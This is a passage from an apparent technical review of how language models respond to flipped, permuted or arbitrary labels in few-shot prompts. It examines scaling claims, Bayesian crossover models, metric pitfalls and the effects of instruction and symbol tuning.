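The prompt listed labelled points from both sides of the threshold, 16 from each in the main test, and the model had to classify a new point without seeing $w$ or $t$. With 16 coordinates per point, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. Each score comes from 100 questions, so a gap of 10 points has a standard error of about 7 points if the runs were independent. That gap alone could easily be chance. The largest model still beat guessing with 64 coordinates, while the smaller ones were close to guessing with 16 coordinates, which is stronger evidence that the largest model was better at the task.

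All three sizes of PaLM, by contrast, could do the task with up to eight coordinates, the most that would fit in the prompt, and the 540-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion one. Wei and colleagues accept in their appendix that size alone does not produce this ability and that something else about the Codex models must be responsible. No model from either family beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, on the same points.

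### Does the ability appear suddenly?

The evidence for emergence relies heavily on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of those in the InstructGPT and Codex families. Wei and colleagues assumed that the models in each family were ordered from smaller to larger. The families also differed in training, and the researchers could not tell whether InstructGPT and GPT-3 shared the same base models. A difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 may therefore be unrelated to size.

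Davinci probably has 175 billion parameters, but the paper counts it as a small model because it behaves like the small ones. Under that rule, no model could be a counterexample, since any large model that kept to its priors would be reclassified as small.

PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three base models differ only in size, with the same training data and procedure. But each is about eight times as large as the one before. Results from sizes so far apart can show that larger models follow wrong labels more, but not whether the increase is steady or happens suddenly at some threshold. The unrelated-label results do not suggest a common threshold either, since PaLM's jumps on RTE and ETHOS came at different sizes.

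The scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. In the study, a model counts as able to override its prior if its accuracy drops below 50%. In the following-rate formula, accuracy crosses 50% exactly when $f$ crosses one half, however well the model classifies. A model that follows the wrong labels on 45% of questions therefore fails the test, while one that follows them on 55% passes. The invented series below shows a second effect.

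| Model | Correct classification ($a$) | Following rate ($f$) | Accuracy with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 70% | 10% | 66% |
| B | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 85% | 70% | 36% |
| E (largest) | 90% | 90% | 18% |

Both abilities improve by equal steps from each model to the next, yet accuracy falls by 6, 10, 14 and then 18 points. The drops grow because a better classifier loses more accuracy when it follows flipped labels. In a plot of accuracy, A and B would seem to mostly ignore the labels, and D and E would seem to have acquired a new ability. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites a general version of this objection from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that apparent emergence may reflect the choice of metric.

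Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, made a finer measurement within a single model family. They tested four Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 demonstrations per prompt and four distinctions (animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, good or bad). They scored each prompt by its margin, the log probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. A margin of zero means no preference, and a positive margin on flipped prompts means the model favours the flipped mapping.

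Each prompt appeared once with the usual words as labels and once with the words exchanged. This let them split the margin into a part $R$ that follows the demonstrations and a part $P$ that follows the meaning of the words. The two parts add together when the labels are correct and oppose each other when they are flipped:

$$M_{\text{correct}} = R + P \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

The last column below converts each average flipped margin into the probability of the demonstrated label, counting only the two labels.

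| Qwen3 base model | $R$ | $P$ | Flipped margin | Demonstrated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 74% |

A model that ignored the demonstrations would have an $R$ of zero, and its flipped margin would be as far below zero as its correct margin is above it. Even the smallest model is far from this, since with flipped labels the effect of the demonstrations roughly cancels out its semantic prior. As size increases, the prior gets stronger, but the effect of the demonstrations grows faster, so larger models increasingly favor the flipped labels.

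This is good evidence against the idea that small models have no such ability, but weaker evidence that the ability changes smoothly with size. The margin changes most between 4 and 8 billion parameters, although model size grows by the smallest factor there, and the uncertainty interval for the 1.7-billion-parameter model's margin includes zero. The series covers only one model family and stops at 8 billion parameters, the size of the smallest PaLM model that Wei and colleagues tested.

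### Small models that follow partway

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with models of similar size. It tests eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to 8 demonstrations, and concludes that small models "cannot flip their labels". Its own accuracy figures do not support this. The rates below come from its scores on SST-2 with 8 demonstrations.

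| Model | Correct labels | Inverted labels | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |

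Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the paper discusses most, has a following rate of about 53%, estimated from its accuracy of 47.4%. Guessing or a constant answer could also produce that accuracy, so the estimate needs to be checked on each class separately. The base version's accuracy of 37.4% is better evidence, because neither guessing nor a constant answer would produce it on a roughly balanced test. The base model must have distinguished the two kinds of review and often given the opposite label. It has 8 billion parameters, while davinci, which never fell clearly below chance, has 175 billion, so parameter count evidently doesn't explain the difference between them. Llama is a much newer model, and differences in training are the most likely explanation.

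The rates in the table also don't rise steadily with size. Gemma's rate goes from 25% to 11% to 35% as the model grows, and the largest Gemma model follows wrong labels less often than a Llama model a quarter of its size.

The paper's conclusion comes from its headline metric, the "semantic override rate", which was exactly zero in every condition. It is the probability that an answer $\hat{y}$ is both the true label $y^*$ and the label that the inverted mapping $\phi$ assigns:

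$$P\left[\hat{y} = y^* \ \text{and}\ \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\right]$$

Inverting the labels gives every item a label other than its true one, so $\phi(y^*)$ never equals $y^*$. No answer can equal both, so the rate is zero whether a model follows the inverted labels perfectly, ignores them, or answers at random. The paper treats the zeros across 320 experimental conditions as its decisive finding, but they follow from the definition.

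Elsewhere the paper describes the override rate in words as correctness under the flipped meanings, which would be a sensible measure. It also reports that measure but calls it "prompt alignment", and the value for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2 is 52.6%.

A weaker version of the claim holds on tasks with more than two classes. On AG News, where the labels rotate among four topics, the same model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the demonstrated one 20.8%, which is less than the 25% expected from guessing. About a third of its answers matched neither. The wrong labels seem to have confused the model without teaching it the new mapping. Eight demonstrations provide only about two per topic, so the result may be due more to the prompt than to the model's size.

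These results are also hard to compare with the earlier ones because the number of demonstrations differs. Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations on two-class tasks, four times the maximum here. On SST-2, the base Llama model's accuracy under inverted labels was 83.4% with two demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, and it may well have kept falling with more. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to flip its labels on financial sentiment than to adopt a persona. The prompts in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* also began with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, which reinforces the ordinary meaning of the labels.

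In the earlier study, the models that got clearly below chance were from the InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM families, and GPT-3 was the family that never did. The paper misreports this too, stating that GPT-3 could eventually flip its labels while smaller models could not.

Other results also suggest that smaller models follow wrong labels. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, loses accuracy under permuted labels, and models with 7 to 14 billion can learn off-by-one addition (1 + 1 = 3) from worked examples. Liu produced a more extreme effect by wrongly labelling all eight animal descriptions in the prompt "cat". Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters then recognised descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, and four of them never did. With balanced, correct labels, the six models recognised dogs 51% to 86% of the time.

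Giving every example the same wrong label is a different test from flipping the labels, because the label doesn't depend on the input and a model can reproduce the pattern by repeating one word. Liu also reports that larger models show a stronger effect, but in the main comparison that trend comes mostly from the control condition, which used balanced labels. Pythia-1B and Qwen3-8B both scored 0% with identical wrong labels. The gap is wider for Qwen3-8B because it scored 86% with balanced labels, while Pythia-1B scored 56%. Pythia-1B's result does refute any broad claim that small models disregard the labels in a prompt.

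### Models that are not transformers

Nearly all the models so far are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information directly from earlier parts of the prompt. State-space models such as Mamba instead compress the prompt into a fixed-size running summary, and hybrid models combine the two approaches. If models needed attention to follow flipped labels, state-space models should not follow them.

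Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared seven models of all three kinds, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On 16 datasets, including hate speech and sentiment, they consistently replaced each correct answer with one of the incorrect options. They made the same replacement in the test questions, so following the demonstrations counted as correct. All seven models did better with flipped demonstrations than with none. Adding more flipped demonstrations helped the transformers most.

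These gains may be compatible with the claim that small models cannot follow flipped labels, because they are measured against a score with no demonstrations, which can be very low. Suppose a model classifies 70% of items correctly on a two-class task. Under the flipped answer key, it scores 30% before it has seen any demonstrations. If the flipped demonstrations merely reduced it to guessing, its score would rise to 50%, a gain of 20 points with no mapping learned. The result does show that wrong labels change the answers of state-space models as well as transformers, but these models would have to score above chance to show that they had adopted the new mapping.

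### When the demonstrations are right and the prior is wrong

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) covers a much wider range of sizes but addresses a different question. Its models take images as well as text. Shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible, such a model often answers "2", because peacocks usually have two. The researchers put correctly answered examples in the prompt, some with altered images of this kind, and checked whether the model began to report what was in the picture.

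Unlike in a flipped-label test, the prior here is wrong and the demonstrations are right, so following the demonstrations raises accuracy. They also show that the question is about the image, rather than giving any word a new meaning.

The main series was Qwen3-VL, with models of 2 to 235 billion parameters. On images altered to contradict the prior, 16 demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 235-billion model by 27.2 percentage points and that of the 32-billion model by 15.1. On ordinary images, accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 for the smaller. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, they should have helped equally on both kinds of image, so the difference suggests that they weakened the prior. The 4- and 8-billion models had smaller gains, which were less concentrated on the altered images. On one task, judging which way an object faces,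 the 8-billion model scored 11.5 points lower on the altered images with demonstrations than without.

This fits the view that larger models give demonstrations more weight relative to their priors, and here that tendency is useful. It is only indirect evidence about flipped labels, because a model also needs visual skill to benefit from the demonstrations. The demonstrations helped less with animals that had four or five legs and did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes. A small model may therefore gain little because it cannot read the image well enough, even if it gives the demonstrations as much weight as a large one does.

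Larger models are more easily influenced by some parts of a prompt and less easily by others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much an irrelevant word placed before a question raises the probability that a model will produce that word. Across the Cerebras-GPT family, larger models were less affected by distracting words related in meaning to the question, but more likely to copy unrelated ones. This copying probably can't explain label-following by itself, because a balanced flipped prompt contains both labels equally often, so copying should make both more likely.

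There appears to be no published flipped-label test of a frontier model from 2026. For text classification, PaLM-540B is still the largest model of known size with published results, so it is not known whether larger models follow wrong labels even more. Testing a current commercial assistant might not settle this, because its extensive further training could also affect the result. Flan-PaLM's much lighter instruction tuning was enough to keep its accuracy from falling below chance.

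## Changing the number of examples, and why models cross over

Most comparisons between model sizes used a fixed number of demonstrations, and that number can decide the result. For example, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B mostly gave film reviews their true labels after two flipped demonstrations but mostly gave the opposite labels after eight. Someone who tested it with only two would conclude that it keeps to its semantic prior and would miss the reversal. The best-developed explanation is that demonstrations act as evidence about which task the prompt contains, and the model's answer changes once this evidence outweighs the prior.

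### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that ordinary documents tend to keep to one pattern. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model will predict the rest of a biography better if it can tell from the opening lines that the text is one, so training on prediction rewards inferring the pattern, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. Few ordinary documents look like a prompt that lists people with their nationalities, but a model can still infer the concept that the entries share and use it to complete the last one.

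If $z$ stands for a concept, the prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid D, x, z)\, p(z \mid D, x), \qquad p(z \mid D, x) \propto p(D, x \mid z)\, p(z)$$

The second expression is Bayes' rule. The prior $p(z)$ comes from pretraining, and the demonstrations shift weight toward the concepts that predict them well.

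Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the most probable answer becomes the best possible one. The main condition is that each demonstration carries enough information about the right concept to outweigh the error from the unnatural jumps between demonstrations. The proof assumes that the language model has matched its training data exactly and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process in which unseen states produce the visible tokens.

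It also assumes that the right concept started with some weight, which is the assumption most in doubt for flipped labels. If pretraining gave the flipped mapping no weight, no number of demonstrations could make the model adopt it. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, small transformers trained on artificial text from five concepts learned from prompts based on those concepts, but failed on prompts based on five new ones. Internet text is far more varied and includes text that redefines words, so a model trained on it may well give the flipped mapping a small weight.

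### Two hypotheses and a crossover point

With flipped labels, the calculation needs only two concepts, the usual mapping and the flipped one. Suppose the model classifies each input correctly with confidence $c$. When an unfavourable review comes with the label "positive", the usual mapping gave that label a probability of $1-c$ and the flipped mapping gave it $c$. If the demonstrations are independent, the log odds after $k$ of them are

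$$\log\frac{p(\text{flipped} \mid D)}{p(\text{usual} \mid D)} = \log\frac{p(\text{flipped})}{p(\text{usual})} + k \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The model crosses over when the total passes zero. The formula gives the same result for a mistake and a deliberate recoding, since both produce the same labels.

In an example with invented numbers, the prior odds of the flipped mapping are one in a million, and their natural logarithm is about −13.8. A model with 95% confidence gains $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ nats per demonstration and crosses over at the fifth. A model with 60% confidence gains $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ nats per demonstration and crosses over at the 35th. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to the flipped mapping.

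| Flipped demonstrations | Model with 95% confidence | Model with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 71% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 35 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 92% |

With 16 demonstrations, one model has switched completely and the other has hardly moved, although both update on the evidence the same way. This could explain why larger models follow flipped labels more often in tests with a fixed number of demonstrations. Larger models may also have stronger priors, but that need not cancel the effect, because the number of demonstrations needed to cross over grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the flipped labels. If the 95% model had started at odds of one in a trillion, it would still have crossed over at the tenth demonstration.

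The example assumes that the model's best guess about each review is right, which favors the weaker classifier. A well-calibrated model with 60% confidence is wrong about four reviews in ten, and the flipped labels on those reviews look like evidence for the usual mapping. With these errors included, the average gain per demonstration is $(2c-1)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 2.65 nats for the 95% model and 0.08 for the 60% model. On average, the 95% model would cross over after about 6 demonstrations and the 60% model after about 170.

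At $c = 0.5$ the demonstrations carry no information and the model never crosses over. This may partly explain a result in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), where prompting alone did very poorly with flipped labels on Navigate, the task of deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. A model that can't trace the route can't detect that the answers are reversed. But a strong prior about what "yes" and "no" mean would produce the same failure.

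### How quickly real models cross over

The scores of the base Llama-3.1-8B model on SST-2 allow a rough check. If we use its accuracy after correct labels to estimate $a$, its following rates are 10%, 30% and 65% after two, four and eight flipped demonstrations. In log odds, these rates are −2.2, −0.8 and 0.6. Each doubling of the demonstrations added about 1.4 nats, so the gain per added demonstration fell from about 0.7 to 0.4.

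The model moved in the direction the simple formula predicts, but far more slowly. Under the formula, a classifier with 92% confidence should gain 2.4 nats per demonstration, enough to take it from 10% to 94% between the second and the fourth. Averaging may explain some of the gap, because if some prompts switch the model early and others late, the average rises slowly even when each individual change is abrupt. The demonstrations may also be partly redundant, so that the eighth reversed review adds less than the second.

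Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, allow for this kind of slowness with an efficiency term. Their formula gives the expected probability of the next demonstrated answer after $n$ examples:

$$p = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior weights of the demonstrated task and its alternatives, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities they assign to a demonstrated answer, and $K$ is the number of full-strength examples that one real example counts as. Setting $K = 1$, $P^+ = 0.95$ and $P^- = 0.05$ reproduces the calculation above, in which the flipped label has a probability of 69% after five demonstrations.

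They compared the Bayesian formula with three others on small models trained on artificial text like Xie and colleagues'. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a learning curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the smallest error, 4.9% of the average value against 6.2% for the next best. When they fitted whole curves, a logistic formula did slightly better. The artificial text was generated from a mixture of concepts, which made it a favourable test for a Bayesian formula.

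*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* makes a similar proposal for full-sized models. It combines demonstrations with activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The proposed log odds are

$$\log o = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $b$ the prior log odds, $m$ the strength of the steering and $a$ its effect per unit of strength. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the demonstrations provide, and $\alpha$ makes each one count for less than the one before. Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior, and moves the crossover point to

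$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The discount can greatly delay the crossover. In the invented example, with no steering and $\gamma$ set to each model's gain, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would raise the crossover points from about 5 and 35 demonstrations to about 22 and 1,160.

The paper's flipped-label test uses a task from the many-shot experiments of Agarwal and colleagues (2024), whose prompts were far longer than usual few-shot prompts. The task permutes the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from Financial Phrasebank. Across different numbers of demonstrations and steering strengths, the formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.96 with the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to the permuted label.

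This is good evidence that the prior and the demonstrations roughly add up in log odds, but it is less decisive than the high correlation suggests. The formula has four fitted constants, and any two S-shaped curves that rise in about the same place will correlate strongly. The cross-validation held out steering strengths, so it did not test whether a formula fitted to short prompts can predict behaviour on long ones. The paper adds $\alpha$ because earlier work had found power-law learning curves, not because it follows from Bayes' rule, which would make it zero for independent examples.

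The test also doesn't show that better classifiers cross over sooner. The formula counts how many labels disagree with the usual mapping, but doesn't account for how clearly the model can classify each input. The closest evidence in the paper comes from a different task, in which demonstrations lead a model to answer questions as a given personality would. Llama-3.1-70B started doing this after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. That could mean the larger model learned more from each example, or that its prior against the personality was weaker.

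A tester could check this account more directly by recording the model's zero-shot probability for each demonstration's true label, converting it to log odds, and adding these up over the prompt. If the account is right, prompts with larger totals should flip the model sooner, even when they have the same number of demonstrations. The rest of the prompt should stay the same. In their study of image questions, Wang and colleagues kept one instruction template for every count from 0 to 32 and reused ten fixed sets of demonstrations at each nonzero count, with balanced labels where possible.

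### Whether larger models just pick up more noise

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation. They argue that a larger model uses more features of its input, including some irrelevant to the answer, and so picks up more noise. They prove this for two kinds of very small network, both trained to solve problems from examples in a prompt.

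In the linear regression setting, each label is a number computed as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. The network has one layer of simplified attention. Its size is the rank $r$ of its main weight matrix, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. The best network of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ directions in which the inputs vary most. If those directions already contain everything relevant, a larger network of rank $r'$ gains nothing from the extra ones, and its expected squared error is higher by about

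$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\left(S + \sigma^2\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $S$ the strength of the signal and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels.

In the parity setting, each input has a set of hidden features with values of +1 or −1, and the label indicates whether two particular features match. Most training tasks use a few important features. A network's size is its number of attention heads, each of which compares parts of the prompt in its own way. The best small network covers only the important features, while the best large one covers all the features. In an example with eight features, two of them important, the small network needs four heads and the large one eight, and the small one picks up half as much noise. A larger network still does better when a task depends on features that the smaller one doesn't cover.

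The proofs cover random label noise, not the flipping of every label. In the regression network, the prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstrated labels, so flipping every label reverses the sign of the prediction at any rank. In the parity setting, the heads of the best networks come in pairs with opposite signs, and flipping every label leaves the answer unchanged at either size. So neither setting explains why large and small language models respond differently when every label is flipped. The regression networks also have no semantic prior to override, because a rule and its reverse are equally common in their training.

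The theory is more relevant to prompts in which only some labels are wrong. Even there, its models have just one or two layers of simplified attention, with size measured by rank or number of heads, and are much simpler than a language model with billions of parameters.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, using 16 demonstrations. As the share of flipped labels rose, the larger models lost more accuracy, in both base and chat versions. This is a useful replication, but the Bayesian account also predicts it. In another experiment, they added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews. In the final layer, Llama-2-13B attended mainly to the original review, while Llama-2-70B attended to both. That fits the idea that larger models use more of the prompt, although attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence changed the answer.

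Varying the number of demonstrations separates the two explanations better. In the regression formula, the extra error from noise is divided by the number of demonstrations, $M$, so four times as many demonstrations reduce it to a quarter. If flipped labels are evidence for a new mapping, more of them should lower accuracy further. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks after one inverted demonstration and over 40 after eight. For consistently flipped labels, the evidence explanation fits these results better.

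### Curves that level off

The Bayesian account also predicts that the usual mapping should lose all its weight as flipped demonstrations accumulate. If both mappings are equally easy to apply, the model should become as confident in the flipped labels as it would be in correct ones. Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models by adding flipped demonstrations until the prompt was full and scoring the answers against the flipped mapping. They found that the models did not reach the predicted confidence.

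The large models that Kossen and colleagues highlight beat guessing, so they learned something of the new mapping. But their confidence levelled off below what they reached with correct labels. On SST-2, the entropy of LLaMa-2-7B's predictions was 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. Complete uncertainty between two labels would give an entropy of 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. The gap was 0.48 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.17 for the 70-billion one. On AG News, which has four classes, the gap grew with model size instead, from 0.75 to 1.00. The researchers conclude that demonstrations cannot remove the effect of what a model learned about labels in pretraining.

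Kossen and colleagues therefore reject the claim that large models can override their priors. Much of this disagreement comes from using different standards. The earlier size comparison measured whether a model's accuracy against the true labels fell below 50%. Kossen and colleagues used a harder test, which a model can fail even if it passes the first: whether its probabilities come to match those it gives after correct labels. Their results with the unrelated labels A and B do support the idea of a prior, because models learned both assignments of these labels about equally well, more slowly than correct labels but faster than flipped ones.

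One possible reply from defenders of the Bayesian account is that the curves were still rising, but too slowly to notice. If evidence grows as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, the first 25 demonstrations contribute $5\gamma$ and the next 25 only about $2.1\gamma$. Kossen and colleagues think it unlikely that more demonstrations would close the gap, but they couldn't test this because their prompts had no room for more.

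The other reply is that a model may infer the flipped mapping with certainty and still apply it unreliably. In Arora and colleagues' formula, the curve levels off at $P^+$, which can differ between tasks. If a model applies the usual mapping with 95% confidence but the flipped one with only 80%, its curve for flipped labels will level off at 80% however many demonstrations it gets. This seems plausible, since the model has had far less training on the flipped mapping. But it makes the account harder to refute, because a plateau at almost any height would fit.

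### When the order of the examples matters

In the two-hypothesis formula, the order of the demonstrations does not matter. If a prompt has equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, and all are equally clear, their contributions cancel and the log odds return to the prior. The model should then answer using the labels' usual meaning, whichever kind came first.

Kossen and colleagues tested this by changing the labels partway through a prompt. Some prompts began with correct labels and switched to flipped ones, some did the reverse, and others alternated after every demonstration. Even after the model had seen equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, its predictions differed between the three arrangements on almost every combination of model and task. Models leaned towards whichever mapping they had just seen, usual or flipped. This differs from the recency bias described earlier, which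 favours a particular label rather than a rule for assigning labels.

That result contradicts the simple formula, but not every Bayesian model. The conventions in a text sometimes change partway through, and a Bayesian learner that allowed for this would give more weight to recent examples.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test the account in another way. Suppose a model has seen the results for 50 patients in a clinical trial and predicts the next patient's result. It then makes the same prediction again, but only after inventing results for some of the missing patients. The invented results contain no new information, so a Bayesian learner that treats the patients as interchangeable should make the same prediction on average, though it may change in any one run. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

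Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property they tested held when the models generated short sequences, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer ones. They conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The result is evidence against exact Bayesian inference on interchangeable examples, but it is weaker evidence about flipped labels. In those tests, the tester supplies the demonstrations and the model generates only one answer, so a Bayesian formula could still approximate the average learning curve.

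The order of the examples mattered even in the experiments that introduced the Bayesian account. When Xie and colleagues tried every ordering of the same four examples, the accuracy of their small transformer varied by 10% to 40%. Someone looking for a crossover point could therefore mistake a run of unlucky orderings for a change of mapping.

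## Changing the training and the instructions

Two versions of one model can differ in how readily they follow wrong labels. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed flipped labels on SST-2 more often than the instruction-tuned version, but the gap was modest and comes from a single dataset. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed a model's training or told the model in the prompt what the labels meant.

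### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

Google made Flan-PaLM by training PaLM further on about 1,800 tasks, many phrased as instructions and some with demonstrations in the prompt. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues gave the same prompts to PaLM and Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were foo and bar. The gap was widest at 8 billion parameters, where Flan-PaLM led by 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Flan-PaLM lost this advantage when every label was flipped. PaLM's accuracy then fell well below chance, but Flan-PaLM's did not at any size.

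Flan-PaLM's extra training could make it better at learning a mapping from demonstrations but worse at following a flipped one because it rewarded two habits. Some of the training prompts contained demonstrations, so the model practiced using them. The labels were also ordinary words with their ordinary meanings, so relying on those meanings always helped. When the labels are foo and bar, which have no relevant meaning, only the first habit affects the answer. When the labels are flipped, using the demonstrations leads to one answer and relying on the labels' ordinary meanings leads to another.

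The split that Gao and Gao used for Qwen3 shows how instruction tuning can help with unrelated labels but hurt with flipped ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tuning raises $R$, the pull of the demonstrations, from 3 to 4 and $P$, the pull of the words' meaning, from 2 to 5. With unrelated labels, the margin is $R$, so it rises from 3 to 4. With flipped labels, the margin is $R - P$, so it falls from 1 to −1, and the probability of the demonstrated label drops from 73% to 27%.

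Wei and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning strengthened both abilities, but the use of semantic priors more. They leave open whether the tuned models acquired stronger priors or only came to rely more on the ones they already had.

The result may be specific to Flan-PaLM's training. OpenAI also trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, yet one of them, text-davinci-002, had the lowest published score with flipped labels in the same study. Wei and colleagues could not isolate the effect of its instruction tuning because they did not know which base model it came from. Perhaps the base model would have followed the flipped labels even more often, or OpenAI's training included fewer classification tasks with fixed labels. In either case, instruction tuning alone is not enough to predict that a model will resist wrong labels.

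### Training on arbitrary symbols

If ordinary labels in the training data taught Flan-PaLM to rely on what labels mean, training it with meaningless labels should undo some of the effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*.

They built the training data from 22 public classification datasets. For each prompt, they

1. drew between 2 and 10 demonstrations per class and a random format for the inputs and labels;
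2. removed any instruction that described the task;
3. replaced each class's label with a symbol drawn at random from about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words;
4. trained the model to predict the right symbol.

A film review might then have the label "foo" in one prompt and a number in the next. The model can't infer the task from the prompt's wording or the label, so it has to work out the mapping from the demonstrations. The training was short, at 4,000 steps for the two smaller models and 1,000 for the largest, and used no flipped labels.

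For the flipped-label test, the researchers used six two-class datasets that the model had not trained on, with four demonstrations per class. They flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key, so a high score means the model followed the flipped labels, the opposite of what it meant in the PaLM comparison. The table shows the average gain from symbol tuning on this test, along with accuracy on all eleven datasets when the prompt had no instruction. Guessing would score 42.4% on the eleven datasets.

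| Flan-PaLM model | Gain with flipped labels | Ordinary labels, before and after | Unrelated labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26.5 points | 61.6% → 54.3% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 33.7 points | 70.0% → 70.8% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 34.0 points | 77.4% → 78.8% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

These gains are large, but they started from a very low base. After symbol tuning, the models' average scores with flipped labels were still not significantly better than guessing. If the largest model ended near 50%, it began near 16%, the expected score for a model that classifies 84% of items correctly and never follows the flipped labels. This helps to interpret Flan-PaLM's chance-level scores in the earlier study, which could have meant that it was guessing or that it followed the flipped labels half the time. With fewer demonstrations, at least, the model clearly kept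 to the labels' ordinary meanings.

A final score near 50% is ambiguous in the same way. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for the two larger models, because their accuracy held up with ordinary labels and rose with unrelated labels. The score is also an average across datasets, and on some of them, including SUBJ, the tuned models followed the flipped labels much more often than chance. The 8-billion-parameter model's result is harder to interpret. Its accuracy with ordinary labels fell by 7.3 points, which the researchers suggest may be due to overfitting, so some of its gain with flipped labels may only mean that the training damaged its prior.

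More direct evidence came from retraining the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models on blends of symbol-tuning data and the original instruction data. A blend with only 16% symbol-tuning data substantially changed accuracy with unrelated labels, and larger shares had little further effect. But the models kept getting better at following flipped labels as the share rose. This pattern would be expected if models need only a little practice to learn mappings from demonstrations, while every ordinary label in the training data strengthens the prior they must override to follow a flipped label.

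Size also mattered less than training here. The gains at 62 and 540 billion parameters were nearly identical, although the larger model had a quarter as many training steps. At every size, symbol tuning brought the average back to about the level of the original PaLM or higher.

### Training on the reversed task itself

Symbol tuning aims to change how a model treats demonstrations in general. A more direct approach is to train the model on the task with reversed answers. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, a December 2025 study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, did this with Gemma-2, an open model family.

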